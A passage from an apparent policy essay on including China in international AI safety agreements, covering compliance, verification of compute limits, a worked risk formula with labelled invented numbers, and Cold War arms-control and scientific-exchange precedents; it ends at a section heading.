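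Downs and colleagues admitted some exceptions, including the treaties at the end of the Cold War that cut weapons deeply without provisions for enforcement. They doubted that these cuts were as deep as they looked, because the collapsing Soviet Union would probably have reduced its forces anyway. This reply is reasonable, but it makes their theory harder to refute, since its defenders can always argue that a critic's best examples were shallow. The theory also applies only where each side gains by cheating. If neither side does, as when two drivers agree to keep to the right, an agreement can change behaviour a great deal without punishment.

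By the same argument, China's signature on a statement about AI, or even its full compliance, is weak evidence that inviting it reduced any risk. The better test is whether the talks changed the policy China would otherwise have adopted. If regulators had drafted a rule on testing models before the talks began, only changes to the draft or an earlier adoption date can be credited to the talks. Any estimate will be rough because nobody can observe what would have happened without the talks, but it is still better than counting signatures.

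The additional effect may also occur in a democracy. American companies often argue that they cannot slow down while China races ahead. If a Chinese commitment removed that argument and an American government then adopted stricter rules, inviting China would have reduced risk even if China had changed nothing.

### Promises that need no inspector

Whether a change lasts depends partly on the kind of promise. Each side keeps a self-enforcing promise out of its own interest. If a Chinese company discovered that criminals were using its model to design a virus, Beijing would usually want to warn other governments, because an epidemic would reach China too. A government may be tempted to break a verifiable promise, such as a cap on the size of computing clusters, but others have some means of catching it. With an uncheckable promise, a government may be tempted to cheat and others have no means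 of catching it. A pledge to stop secret research on better training methods is close to this type, because the government would be giving up an advantage that rivals could not see.

A promise can be worth having even if outsiders cannot check it. They cannot inspect the software in another country's nuclear command system, for example, so they cannot confirm that a person controls every launch. But no government wants a faulty program to start a nuclear war, so each has a strong reason to comply. Such a promise may change little, however, since a government that already fears accidents will probably take precautions without an agreement.

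Interests can also change. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examined how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They noted that present costs and incentives may hardly matter to a country that AI has made far stronger, and that its leaders may be replaced or change their minds. They wrote about American promises, but both problems apply to Chinese ones. They also doubted that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary. A ruler in a country without free elections or a free press has even less to fear from the public.

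Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumed the NATO countries and China had agreed to cap the computing power used to train AI. The great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations, unless they could switch off each other's chips. Finke would let members leave after extraordinary events with four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long. The remaining members would have time to respond before a newcomer caught up.

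### What inspectors can and cannot detect

Proposals for verifying AI agreements usually focus on chips, because large clusters of them are physical and use a lot of electricity. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals. It argues that inspectors could control declared sites, because they can monitor each chip and, in the worst case, have the power cut off. It also argues that authorities could track new chips from the factory, because only a handful of companies make advanced chips and the memory and machines that go with them. But the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes Huawei's chips, and foreign inspectors could not track those from the factory without Beijing's consent. This is a reason to include China in any agreement that depends on chip tracking.

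Verification is weakest at detecting hidden sites. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. The 10-megawatt detection threshold is based on a test in which a program that classified satellite images identified every data centre above that size and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than the public research suggests.

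Even 10,000 H100s could train a general-purpose model that EU law would presume to pose systemic risk. That presumption applies when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Using Epoch AI's figure for chip speed, the chips could perform that many in about six days at full theoretical speed, or in roughly a month at the slower pace of real training.

A government that deliberately hid a site could probably conceal something larger. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though sites near the upper end would be hard to hide. Public sources link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Further research could probably trace many of the rest, but about a million might remain unaccounted for.

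Estimates are uncertain even for a site that nobody is hiding, such as Horinger. Cottier and Bye counted cooling units on satellite images, looked for water vapour and moving fans, and inferred the number of chips from Huawei's sales and its own disclosures. They excluded a group of nearly identical buildings that had too little cooling for AI servers. Their 90% range ran from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. If an agreement had limited each site to 100,000, this method could not have shown whether Horinger complied. Inspectors on the ground could make a much better estimate, but only if China let them in.

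Images of a building also don't show what its chips are computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use. Software can already distinguish AI training from other work with 95% accuracy when the cloud provider cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against users who disguise their work. The mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature, including meters inside chips, mathematical proof of how a developer trained a model, and hardware that enforces limits by itself. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop meters, and another four years to deploy them widely enough.

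Restrictions on research would be even harder to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the new methods behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out around half of them with less computing power than eight H100s provide, far too little for any known method to detect reliably. But researchers often need larger experiments to confirm that an idea works at scale, and those are easier to detect. The paper lists 28 possible ways to verify restrictions, including interviews, code reviews and rewards for whistleblowers.

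Many verification methods depend on people who are willing to talk. This is a particular problem under authoritarian governments, where an employee who reports a secret project has no independent court or free press to turn to. Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which might help but would also make a government like China's less willing to sign. Verification is therefore likely to work worst in the countries where critics of inclusion most want it.

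Detecting a violation helps only if someone responds to it. Downs and colleagues emphasised that openness deters cheating mainly through the reaction that follows, while Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what that reaction should be. Even with excellent satellite monitoring, an agreement might fail if its members have not agreed how to respond to violations.

### Comparing agreements with invented numbers

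A simple formula can combine most of the premises:

Risk removed = baseline risk × share covered × chance the effect is additional × chance of compliance

The baseline is the probability of the catastrophe without any agreement. The share covered is the fraction of that risk the agreement would eliminate if it worked perfectly. All the numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose the baseline risk is 10%. Governments could sign a broad pledge to develop AI safely, which would cover 30% of the risk but be impossible to verify. Or they could set up a narrow channel for warning each other about dangerous incidents, which would cover only 10% of the risk but be new, useful to everyone and easy to keep open.

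| Agreement (invented) | Share covered | Chance additional | Chance of compliance | Risk removed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad pledge, unverified | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| Narrow warning channel | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Broad pledge with inspectors | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.20 |
| Stricter pledge, unverified | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.48 |
| Warning channel that duplicates an existing one | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |

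The warning channel removes more risk than the unverified pledge, although it covers a third as much. But this ranking is fragile. The pledge would remove more risk if its chance of compliance rose from 0.4 to more than 0.54, if its chance of being additional rose from 0.5 to more than 0.675, or if it covered more than 40.5% of the risk instead of 30%. The ranking would also reverse if either the channel's chance of compliance or its chance of being additional fell below two-thirds. Someone who trusts Beijing slightly more than these estimates imply could reasonably prefer the pledge.

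Changing the baseline multiplies every row equally, so it changes the size of the reductions but not their order. With a baseline of 1%, the pledge would remove 0.06 percentage points and the channel 0.081, and modest political damage could outweigh either.

The inputs also affect one another, as Downs and colleagues would expect, because a stricter pledge is more likely to require something new but also gives governments more reason to cheat. In the table, raising the chance of an additional effect from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the pledge's value because compliance falls by half. Adding inspectors doubles its value, but only if they can detect the violations that matter.

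A government's past record can be misleading because it may include promises to do what the government would have done anyway. If half of the promises in a pledge are of this kind, and the government keeps all of those but only 40% of the others, an observer will see a compliance rate of 70%, although the relevant rate is 40%.

The formula leaves out any danger that cooperation creates. Shared research might help a rival's weapons programme, for example, and a reassuring pledge might lead other governments to neglect their own precautions. If false confidence raised the baseline from 10% to 10.6%, it would cancel almost all the benefit of the unverified pledge.

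### Adding the cost in legitimacy

Prestige for a repressive ruler and the probability of a catastrophe have no common unit, but a decision-maker can still ask how much extra risk they would accept to avoid giving the ruler that prestige. Suppose they would accept 0.5 percentage points to avoid a leaders' signing ceremony for an unverified pledge, but only 0.05 to avoid a channel that officials run without publicity. Subtracting these amounts from the risk reduction each option provides leaves a net benefit of 0.1 points for the pledge and 0.76 for the channel.

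With these costs included, better compliance may no longer be enough to reverse the ranking. If compliance with the pledge rose from 0.4 to 0.6, the pledge would remove 0.9 points of risk, more than the channel, but only 0.4 after subtracting the cost of the ceremony. Compliance would have to exceed 0.84 for the pledge to rank above the channel. Governments could also hold the same talks between lower-ranking officials, which might reduce the political cost without changing the promise.

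An agreement also loses legitimacy by excluding a government, and the comparison should include that loss. For a country as important to AI as China, the loss could be larger than the prestige its rulers would gain from a quiet meeting of officials.

Some critics, perhaps including Truss, will reject the conversion because they think a democracy should not honour a repressive government, however much doing so would reduce risk. Under a weaker version of their position, negotiators would first rule out any agreement that fails Buchanan and Keohane's test on injustice, and only then compare the rest.

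## What arms control with hostile governments achieved

Democracies have often had to weigh making the world safer against raising an unfriendly ruler's prestige, usually in negotiations over weapons. From the 1960s, the United States and its allies made agreements with the Soviet Union, North Korea and Iran, all authoritarian in the sense used here. Judging each agreement means asking what the parties promised, whether anyone checked that they kept their promises, what the agreement changed, and how much standing the authoritarian government gained.

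Some American defence specialists think the record is poor. A contributor to the National Institute for Public Policy's *Proceedings September 2025* (2025) said that decades of arms control had left the United States with too little missile defence and probably too few strategic weapons, and that today's adversaries are "unlikely to solve our security problems for us". This criticism applies mainly to treaties that cap arsenals, and many agreements with hostile governments had smaller aims.

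### Small agreements between enemies

In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, American and Soviet negotiators agreed to set up a direct line between their capitals, soon known as the hotline. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), a telegraph cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio link through Tangier. Each government maintained the line on its own territory and gave four sets of terminals to the other. Neither government needed inspectors, because each would notice if messages stopped arriving.

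*The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) recounts that the strategist Thomas Schelling and a magazine editor, Jess Gorkin, suggested a hotline to American officials in 1958. John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, both showed interest, but talks stalled until the Cuban missile crisis made the need obvious. The two governments chose written messages because phone calls could lead to hasty words and mistranslations.

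The first serious use of the hotline came in June 1967, when Israel fought Egypt, Syria and Jordan in the Six-Day War. *Editorial Note*, from the US State Department's Office of the Historian, counts 20 messages between President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin. On 6 June Johnson complained that Soviet media were falsely reporting that American planes had joined the fighting. American diplomats had already made the same complaint to little effect. This time Moscow checked with its ships in the Mediterranean, learned that the reports were wrong, and dropped them, although Kosygin never told Johnson. Two days later Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*. Kosygin first heard of the attack from Johnson over the hotline and told Egypt.

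On 10 June, with Israeli troops advancing into Syria, Kosygin used the hotline to threaten action, "including military", if Israel did not stop. The Americans made no threat in return. The two leaders exchanged six messages in little more than three hours, and the fighting wound down that day. Johnson later told Kosygin that their messages had eased the situation, but Simon and Simon give most of the credit to the calm American reply. They consider the hotline a poor channel for negotiation, partly because it is faster than a government's other sources of information. That day a KGB officer had instructions to sound out an American official about how Washington would respond to Soviet intervention, but they met too late for the answer to matter.

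The hotline stopped an inflammatory rumour and carried one useful warning, but it also carried an ultimatum. Nobody can show that it prevented a war. It did almost no harm to legitimacy, because the messages were confidential and Kosygin could not use them for publicity. Both governments valued the line enough to modernise it in 1971, 1984 and 1988.

The United States also helped the Soviet Union with nuclear safety without any treaty. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links. These are locks that stop a nuclear weapon from going off unless someone enters an authorised code. An unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons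 secrets. But no American could check what Soviet engineers did with the idea. A government that distrusted its own officers might have built such locks anyway, so the effect of sharing the designs is unknown.

*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), by the American research organisation RAND, concludes from this case that contact between experts can make later cooperation possible, but that help that makes Chinese AI safer could also make it more capable. RAND therefore thinks it may be safer to discuss risk management and incident reporting than technical methods.

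### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s American and Soviet ships and aircraft regularly harassed each other at sea, bumping hulls, staging mock attacks and flying low over decks. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber made several close passes at an American aircraft carrier, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew, according to *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012). Four years later the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which banned simulated attacks and required ships to stay clear of the other side's formations and of vessels launching aircraft. Moscow had wanted fixed minimum distances but, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, accepted the American preference for general rules of conduct.

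The two navies policed the agreement themselves by complaining to each other and holding a yearly review. John Lehman, the American navy secretary, said in 1983 that whenever his officers raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at the next review, "those practices stopped". The Soviets had complaints too, and the Americans changed how their pilots approached Soviet bombers (Winkler, 2022, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*). Incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years, according to Pedrozo. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident.

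Some of this improvement might have happened anyway, because relations between the two countries were already warming in 1972. But the international rules for preventing collisions did not come into force until 1977, so the agreement committed both navies to the substance of those rules five years early. The evidence is also one-sided. McKinney (2019), reviewing Winkler's book *Incidents at Sea*, points out that it uses virtually no Russian sources, so readers can't tell whether Soviet officers thought the Americans were equally at fault.

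Zhang, a Chinese historian, argues that the agreement left the tension between the two countries intact and only changed the form of their confrontation. That may well be true, but two hostile navies that no longer point their guns at each other are less likely to start a war by accident. A more serious weakness was that the agreement covered only the high seas. In 1988, Soviet ships rammed two American warships that had entered waters off Crimea to assert a right of passage. In 2016 and 2017, Russian aircraft flew dangerously close to American ships and planes several times.

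Pedrozo thinks the agreement raised the Soviet Navy's prestige at home and abroad by treating it as the American navy's equal. He opposed a similar agreement with China partly because it would do the same for a much weaker Chinese navy, and might win it a larger share of the defence budget. This is a concrete form of the legitimacy objection, applied to an institution within the regime. Nobody has measured whether the Soviet Navy's new prestige gained it any money or influence.

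The Americans later kept the agreement but showed the Soviet delegates less honour. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, they accused Soviet forces of eight violations in the Barents Sea near one American ship, the USS *Harlan County*. The head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's review in Moscow. A Pentagon lawyer, M. J. Cifrino, objected that the review was the place to seek redress for violations, so the delegation went. It declined the extravagant outings that usually accompanied the talks. The Soviet delegates had toured New York and Newport in 1979, but on their 1981 visit they saw the Smithsonian museums and a home and garden shop in Virginia. Winkler reports that the talks themselves remained cordial.

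### Limits that inspectors checked

In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed to give up all their countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, of which 1,846 were Soviet. Inspectors visited declared bases, watched the destruction, and kept a continuous presence outside one missile factory in each country for 13 years.

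The doubts that Downs and colleagues raised about the depth of late Cold War arms cuts are less convincing for the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Few people in Moscow then expected the Soviet Union to collapse, and the missiles it gave up included the SS-20, a modern weapon it had been deploying against Western Europe for only about a decade. Regular inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States left the treaty. Inspections may have deterred cheating while they lasted, but Russia's interests had also changed by 2014.

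The treaty and the summits around it made Gorbachev very popular in the West but did not make him safe at home. President George H. W. Bush visited Moscow at the end of July 1991 to sign another arms treaty. Less than three weeks later, senior Soviet officials tried to overthrow Gorbachev. This one case does not refute Malis and Smith's finding about the average effect of presidential visits, but it shows that a visit may do little to protect a leader in a severe domestic crisis.

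Inspectors can check a limit only if both sides trust the instruments. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons, but by the mid-1980s neither had ratified it, and they disagreed about how to measure an explosion. *Joint Verification Experiment* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies) describes how each government invited the other's scientists in 1988 to bring their equipment to a nuclear test on its territory. The first test was in Nevada in August, and the second was at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, in September. The Americans' preferred method, CORRTEX, used a cable buried close to the device. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and scientists calculate the size of the explosion from how fast the cable shortens. In a 1988 statement held by the Reagan Library, the White House called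 the method effective and unintrusive and urged Moscow to accept its routine use.

The treaty came into force in 1990. It probably changed few explosions, since both governments had said in 1976 that they would respect the limit. The experiment also produced a method of measurement that both accepted, and working relationships between weapons scientists who had never met. Bucknall and colleagues cite the experiment as a precedent for AI, and they judge verification to be one of the safer subjects for rivals to research together. Any prestige was mutual, since the Soviet flag flew at the Nevada test site and an American military transport landed at Semipalatinsk. The goodwill between the governments did not last. *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough*, from the same centre, describes official silence on both sides at the 2018 anniversary.

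After the Soviet Union broke up, the United States paid to help dismantle its weapons. The Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, which Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar proposed in 1991, bought cutting equipment, transport and secure storage. Over two decades it helped deactivate more than 7,600 strategic nuclear warheads and destroy more than 900 intercontinental missiles, 155 bombers and 33 ballistic-missile submarines. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had together inherited more than 3,000 strategic warheads, and by the end of 1996 they had sent them all to Russia.

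These numbers somewhat overstate the programme's additional effect. Arms treaties already required many of the cuts, and deactivating a warhead usually means removing it from its missile, not destroying it. But the new governments were close to bankrupt, so American money probably made the work faster and safer. Critics worried that the money would free Russian funds for new weapons. Russia gained little standing by accepting aid, and in 2012 it refused to renew the programme on its old terms.

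The programme is also an imperfect example of cooperation with an authoritarian government, because Russia held competitive, if flawed, elections in the 1990s. Russia's later conduct is more relevant. It promised to respect Ukraine's borders when Ukraine gave up its warheads. The warheads, which inspectors could count, did leave Ukraine, but the promise depended on Russia's restraint and lasted 20 years, until it seized Crimea in 2014.

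### Promises that governments broke

The Soviet Union secretly violated the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention from the beginning. The convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. Negotiators accepted this weakness partly because they thought germ weapons had little military use and governments would therefore keep the promise out of self-interest.

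Soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people and developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Western officials had suspicions but little proof until a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the programme in 1992.

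The Biological Weapons Convention did not visibly change Soviet conduct. The United States had already ended its own offensive programme in 1969, so signing did not cause it to disarm while the Soviet Union cheated. The convention did harm by creating false confidence and by giving Moscow respectability as one of its three depositary governments. An unverified pledge to limit AI research would have a similar weakness.

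North Korea broke a promise that inspectors could only partly check. Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, it froze its plutonium reactor and reprocessing plant at Yongbyon and stopped building two larger reactors. In return, the United States promised heavy fuel oil and arranged for an international consortium to build two reactors less suited to making weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, monitored the freeze at Yongbyon, which held for eight years, but during that time North Korea secretly worked on enriching uranium, another route to a bomb.

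In October 2002 American officials confronted North Korea about the enrichment, and the agreement collapsed within months. North Korea expelled the inspectors, extracted plutonium from its stored fuel and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The United States had also fallen behind on its commitments, with fuel deliveries often late and the new reactors years behind schedule.

The Yongbyon reactor made no plutonium for eight years under the agreement, so the agreement was not a complete failure. But it had some political drawbacks. Kim Jong Il received the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, in Pyongyang in October 2000 and took her to a huge stadium display in his honour. The fuel also helped an economy that had just been through a famine. No one can say whether the regime would have fallen without this help, although it had survived the worst of the famine before Albright came.

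### Iran before and after the American withdrawal

The United States, a democracy, was the first party to breach the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. Under the deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% used in weapons, and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. Iran also removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and let the IAEA monitor its nuclear sites more closely. In exchange, the other parties lifted many economic sanctions.

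The IAEA confirmed in January 2016 that Iran had taken the first steps the nuclear deal required. It later reported that Iran was within the main limits, apart from small excesses of heavy water, which some reactors use. American officials estimated that the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one bomb had risen from two or three months to about a year. This was a large, verified change, and Iran had shown no sign of making it without a deal.

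Critics had reasonable complaints about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Several limits would expire after 10 to 15 years, and the deal did not restrict ballistic missiles. In April 2018 Israel published Iranian documents about earlier weapons work that Iran had always denied. Sanctions relief also gave a repressive government more money, some of which it could spend on armed groups abroad. None of this showed that Iran was breaking the deal's limits on enrichment.

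President Trump withdrew the United States from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in May 2018 and restored US sanctions. Iran stayed within the deal's main limits for about a year, then exceeded them in stages. It began enriching uranium to 60% in April 2021, and by June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms at that level, according to the IAEA. That month Israel attacked Iran, and the United States bombed three of its nuclear sites. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. In September Britain, France and Germany brought back UN sanctions, and in October Iran declared that it was no longer bound by the deal. At the start of 2026, inspectors still could not confirm where the 60% uranium was.

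Iran's later breaches are therefore weak evidence of whether authoritarian governments keep their promises when others do. They better illustrate the risk of agreements that one side can abandon after an election. Chinese officials could reasonably wonder whether an American commitment on AI would outlast the president who made it, a problem that Patell and Guest also raise about American promises of restraint.

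### Did the Helsinki Final Act strengthen Soviet rule?

The Helsinki Final Act, which critics attacked for legitimising a repressive government, is the best historical test of the legitimacy objection. The leaders of 35 countries, including Leonid Brezhnev of the Soviet Union and Gerald Ford of the United States, signed it in August 1975. Moscow had wanted a European security conference for two decades, mainly to secure acceptance of Europe's post-war borders and, with them, its control of Eastern Europe. The signatories agreed that those borders were inviolable, though at West Germany's insistence countries could still change them peacefully by agreement. They also promised to respect human rights, help divided families reunite, and let people, books and journalists cross borders more easily. The text was not legally binding, and no inspectors enforced it.

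Many people in the West thought Ford should not have gone to the conference. The exiled Russian writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn called it a betrayal of Eastern Europe, and Reagan, who was preparing to run against Ford, said that all Americans should oppose it. The Soviet press celebrated a diplomatic triumph and printed the full text of the agreement.

The critics were right that Brezhnev gained standing, but the West conceded less than it appeared to. West Germany had already accepted the borders in treaties with Moscow, Warsaw and East Berlin between 1970 and 1972, so Moscow gained mostly a ceremonial confirmation of them. The United States continued to reject the Soviet annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania.

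Daniel Thomas, an American political scientist, argued in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that the agreement ended up weakening Communist rule. In his account, the Communist governments wanted recognition and trade badly enough to sign the human rights clauses, which they expected to ignore. According to the memoirs of Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador to Washington, the clauses worried some members of the Politburo, but the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, assured them that they would remain masters in their own house. Thomas argued that citizens could then quote promises that their own leaders had signed and their own newspapers had printed. When the police arrested them, activists and politicians abroad took up their cases, and the regular conferences that followed Helsinki forced governments to answer. This made the clauses harder to ignore for governments that wanted Western trade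 and respect.

The events that followed fit this account well. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and other Soviet dissidents founded the Moscow Helsinki Group, which collected reports of abuses and sent them to the governments that had signed. Similar groups formed in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia. In January 1977 Czechoslovak dissidents published Charter 77, a manifesto that cited the Final Act. The US Congress created a commission to monitor compliance, and in 1978 American activists founded Helsinki Watch, which grew into Human Rights Watch. In the late 1980s Gorbachev wanted to hold one of the follow-up conferences in Moscow, and Western governments used this to press him to free political prisoners.

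The first of several serious objections to Thomas's account is that dissidents might have organised without Helsinki. Soviet dissidents had been publishing an underground record of abuses since 1968, and Polish intellectuals founded their Workers' Defence Committee in 1976 because the police had beaten and jailed strikers. Charter 77 relied at least as much on two UN human rights covenants, which had just become Czechoslovak law, as on Helsinki. Without Helsinki, these people would probably have quoted other texts, though perhaps not ones that came with regular conferences.

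Repression also worsened before it eased. A Soviet court sent Orlov to a labour camp in 1978, and by 1982 the police had arrested or driven abroad so many members of the Moscow group that the last three still free dissolved it. Someone judging the agreement in 1982 could easily have concluded that it had helped Brezhnev and endangered his opponents.

Finally, the end of Communist rule had other powerful causes. The historian Stephen Kotkin argued in *Uncivil Society* (2009) that organised opposition was tiny almost everywhere outside Poland, and that Communist establishments collapsed under their own debts and incompetence. Gorbachev's refusal to send in troops in 1989 also mattered a great deal, and he had many reasons for it besides Helsinki.

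These objections weaken the claim that Helsinki brought down Communism much more than the claim that it gave dissidents a useful tool. Nor do they support the critics' prediction that the signing would entrench Communist rule in Eastern Europe, which lasted only 14 more years. The case suggests that a ruler can gain standing abroad from an agreement and still face pressure at home, if the agreement contains promises that the ruler's own people care about and other governments keep raising them. An AI agreement limited to biological weapons or computer chips would contain no such promises, and a Chinese dissident could do little with a pledge to test models for dangerous capabilities.

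### How far the record applies to AI

Governments tend to sign the easier of the agreements they might have tried, as Downs and colleagues argued, and talks that fail leave no record of compliance to examine. Undetected cheating also distorts the picture. No defector exposed the Soviet programme until 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention came into force. If another government has broken an agreement without being caught, historians will have counted that agreement as a success.

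The Cold War agreements also depended on rough equality. By the early 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other, so neither could expect to win by refusing to talk. In AI, China is the weaker side because it is short of computing capacity. American leaders may therefore see little reason to accept equal limits, and Chinese leaders may suspect that any limit would keep them in second place. In the unequal bargains with North Korea and Iran, the stronger side offered fuel or sanctions relief in return for restraint, and the restraint did not last long after those benefits stopped.

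Missiles were also easier to count than AI systems. Even so, Schelling complained that after 1972 the superpowers argued over the number of weapons while neglecting accuracy, speed and readiness, which could matter more. AI developers can also evade a numerical limit in ways that a missile factory cannot. As Ansari notes, a company could train a large model, keep it private, and use its answers to train a smaller one that falls below the limit. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), reviewing past attempts to ban or regulate weapons, think that a ban on all military uses of AI is probably infeasible, but that arms control may work in specific cases. The hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement are better models for such cases than the INF Treaty, because they regulated communication and conduct, which did not require counting.

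Even these smaller agreements were between governments. Pedrozo pointed out that an Incidents at Sea Agreement with China would not have covered the fishing trawlers and civilian patrol ships that carried out most of the harassment. An AI agreement could have the same gap, since private companies build most advanced models.

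## Scientific exchange between hostile states

Many of the people who best understand the dangers of AI work at universities and companies, so some of the most useful contacts may not involve diplomats. Scientists from hostile countries have often kept meeting when their governments were barely speaking. Some of these contacts reduced a shared danger, while others let military knowledge leak or mainly helped a government look peaceful.

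### Smallpox

In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, a Soviet deputy health minister, asked the World Health Organization (WHO) to eradicate smallpox. The Soviet Union had just returned to the WHO after most of a decade away. Member states adopted the goal in 1959 but gave it little money until 1966, when they agreed by two votes to pay for a much larger campaign. Smallpox was then killing perhaps two million people a year.

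The Soviet Union donated about 1.4 billion doses of smallpox vaccine between 1958 and 1979, more than any other country. The United States paid for campaigns in 20 countries of West and Central Africa and sent many of the staff. An American company, Wyeth, gave up its royalties on a two-pronged needle that needed only a quarter as much vaccine per person. D. A. Henderson, the American epidemiologist who ran the campaign from Geneva, later recalled that the WHO's director-general expected it to fail and wanted an American in charge so that the United States would take the blame. Health workers in the affected countries did most of the work, and their governments paid about two-thirds of the cost. The last natural infection was in Somalia in October 1977, and the WHO declared smallpox eradicated in May 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

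Both superpowers had selfish reasons to join the smallpox campaign. A traveller returning from India had started an outbreak in Moscow in the winter of 1959–60, and the United States was vaccinating its children against a disease that could only arrive from abroad. Neither had to reveal a secret, because the vaccine was more than 150 years old. Any competent laboratory could test a batch of doses, and case counts showed whether the campaign was working.

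The smallpox eradication campaign may have helped the Soviet germ-weapons programme. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that the Soviet military based its smallpox weapon on a strain that a Soviet medical team had brought back from India. This claim rests largely on Alibek's testimony, and Soviet agents could probably have found a sample elsewhere, since the virus was circulating in dozens of countries. But eradication also ended routine vaccination, so a smallpox weapon would have threatened more people each year. The campaign was still plainly worth it because it saved millions of lives.

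### What historians can credit to Pugwash

The first of the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs brought 22 scientists, three of them Soviet, to the Canadian village of Pugwash in July 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons. They met privately and spoke as individuals. In 1995 the conferences and one of their founders, the physicist Joseph Rotblat, shared the Nobel Peace Prize.

The documents show that Pugwash got a technical proposal to American and Soviet leaders, but they do not support the credit admirers often give it for the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. In 1962, American and Soviet participants proposed placing sealed automatic earthquake detectors, or "black boxes", on each other's territory to catch secret underground tests. Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to Kennedy that December. But the two leaders could not agree on how many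 on-site inspections to allow, so the treaty left underground tests legal and did not need the detectors.

The case that scientific exchange mattered is stronger for the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. At a Pugwash conference in India in 1964, two American physicists, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann, argued that such defences would drive each side to build more missiles. Soviet officials found this absurd at first, and Kosygin rejected the argument when American leaders made it in person in 1967, but Moscow signed the treaty five years later. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that repeated contact with American scientists helped change Soviet thinking. Sceptics can point out that the Soviet defences around Moscow worked poorly and that the United States had begun building its own, so Soviet leaders had good reason to want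 a limit whatever their scientists told them. Historians can show that the argument reached the Soviets through these meetings, but not that Moscow would have refused the treaty without them.

Some American politicians thought Pugwash mainly served Soviet propaganda, and a Senate subcommittee published a hostile report on it in 1961. Soviet participants did need official approval to attend, and they seldom criticised their own government's weapons in public.

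In 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences let seismologists working with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, set up instruments near the Semipalatinsk nuclear test site. The two governments had not achieved this, and Soviet refusal to let foreigners monitor tests on Soviet soil had for decades been a main obstacle to a wider test ban. The Reagan administration did not sponsor the project, but two years later it sent its own scientists to Semipalatinsk for the Joint Verification Experiment.

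### Suspending exchanges over Sakharov

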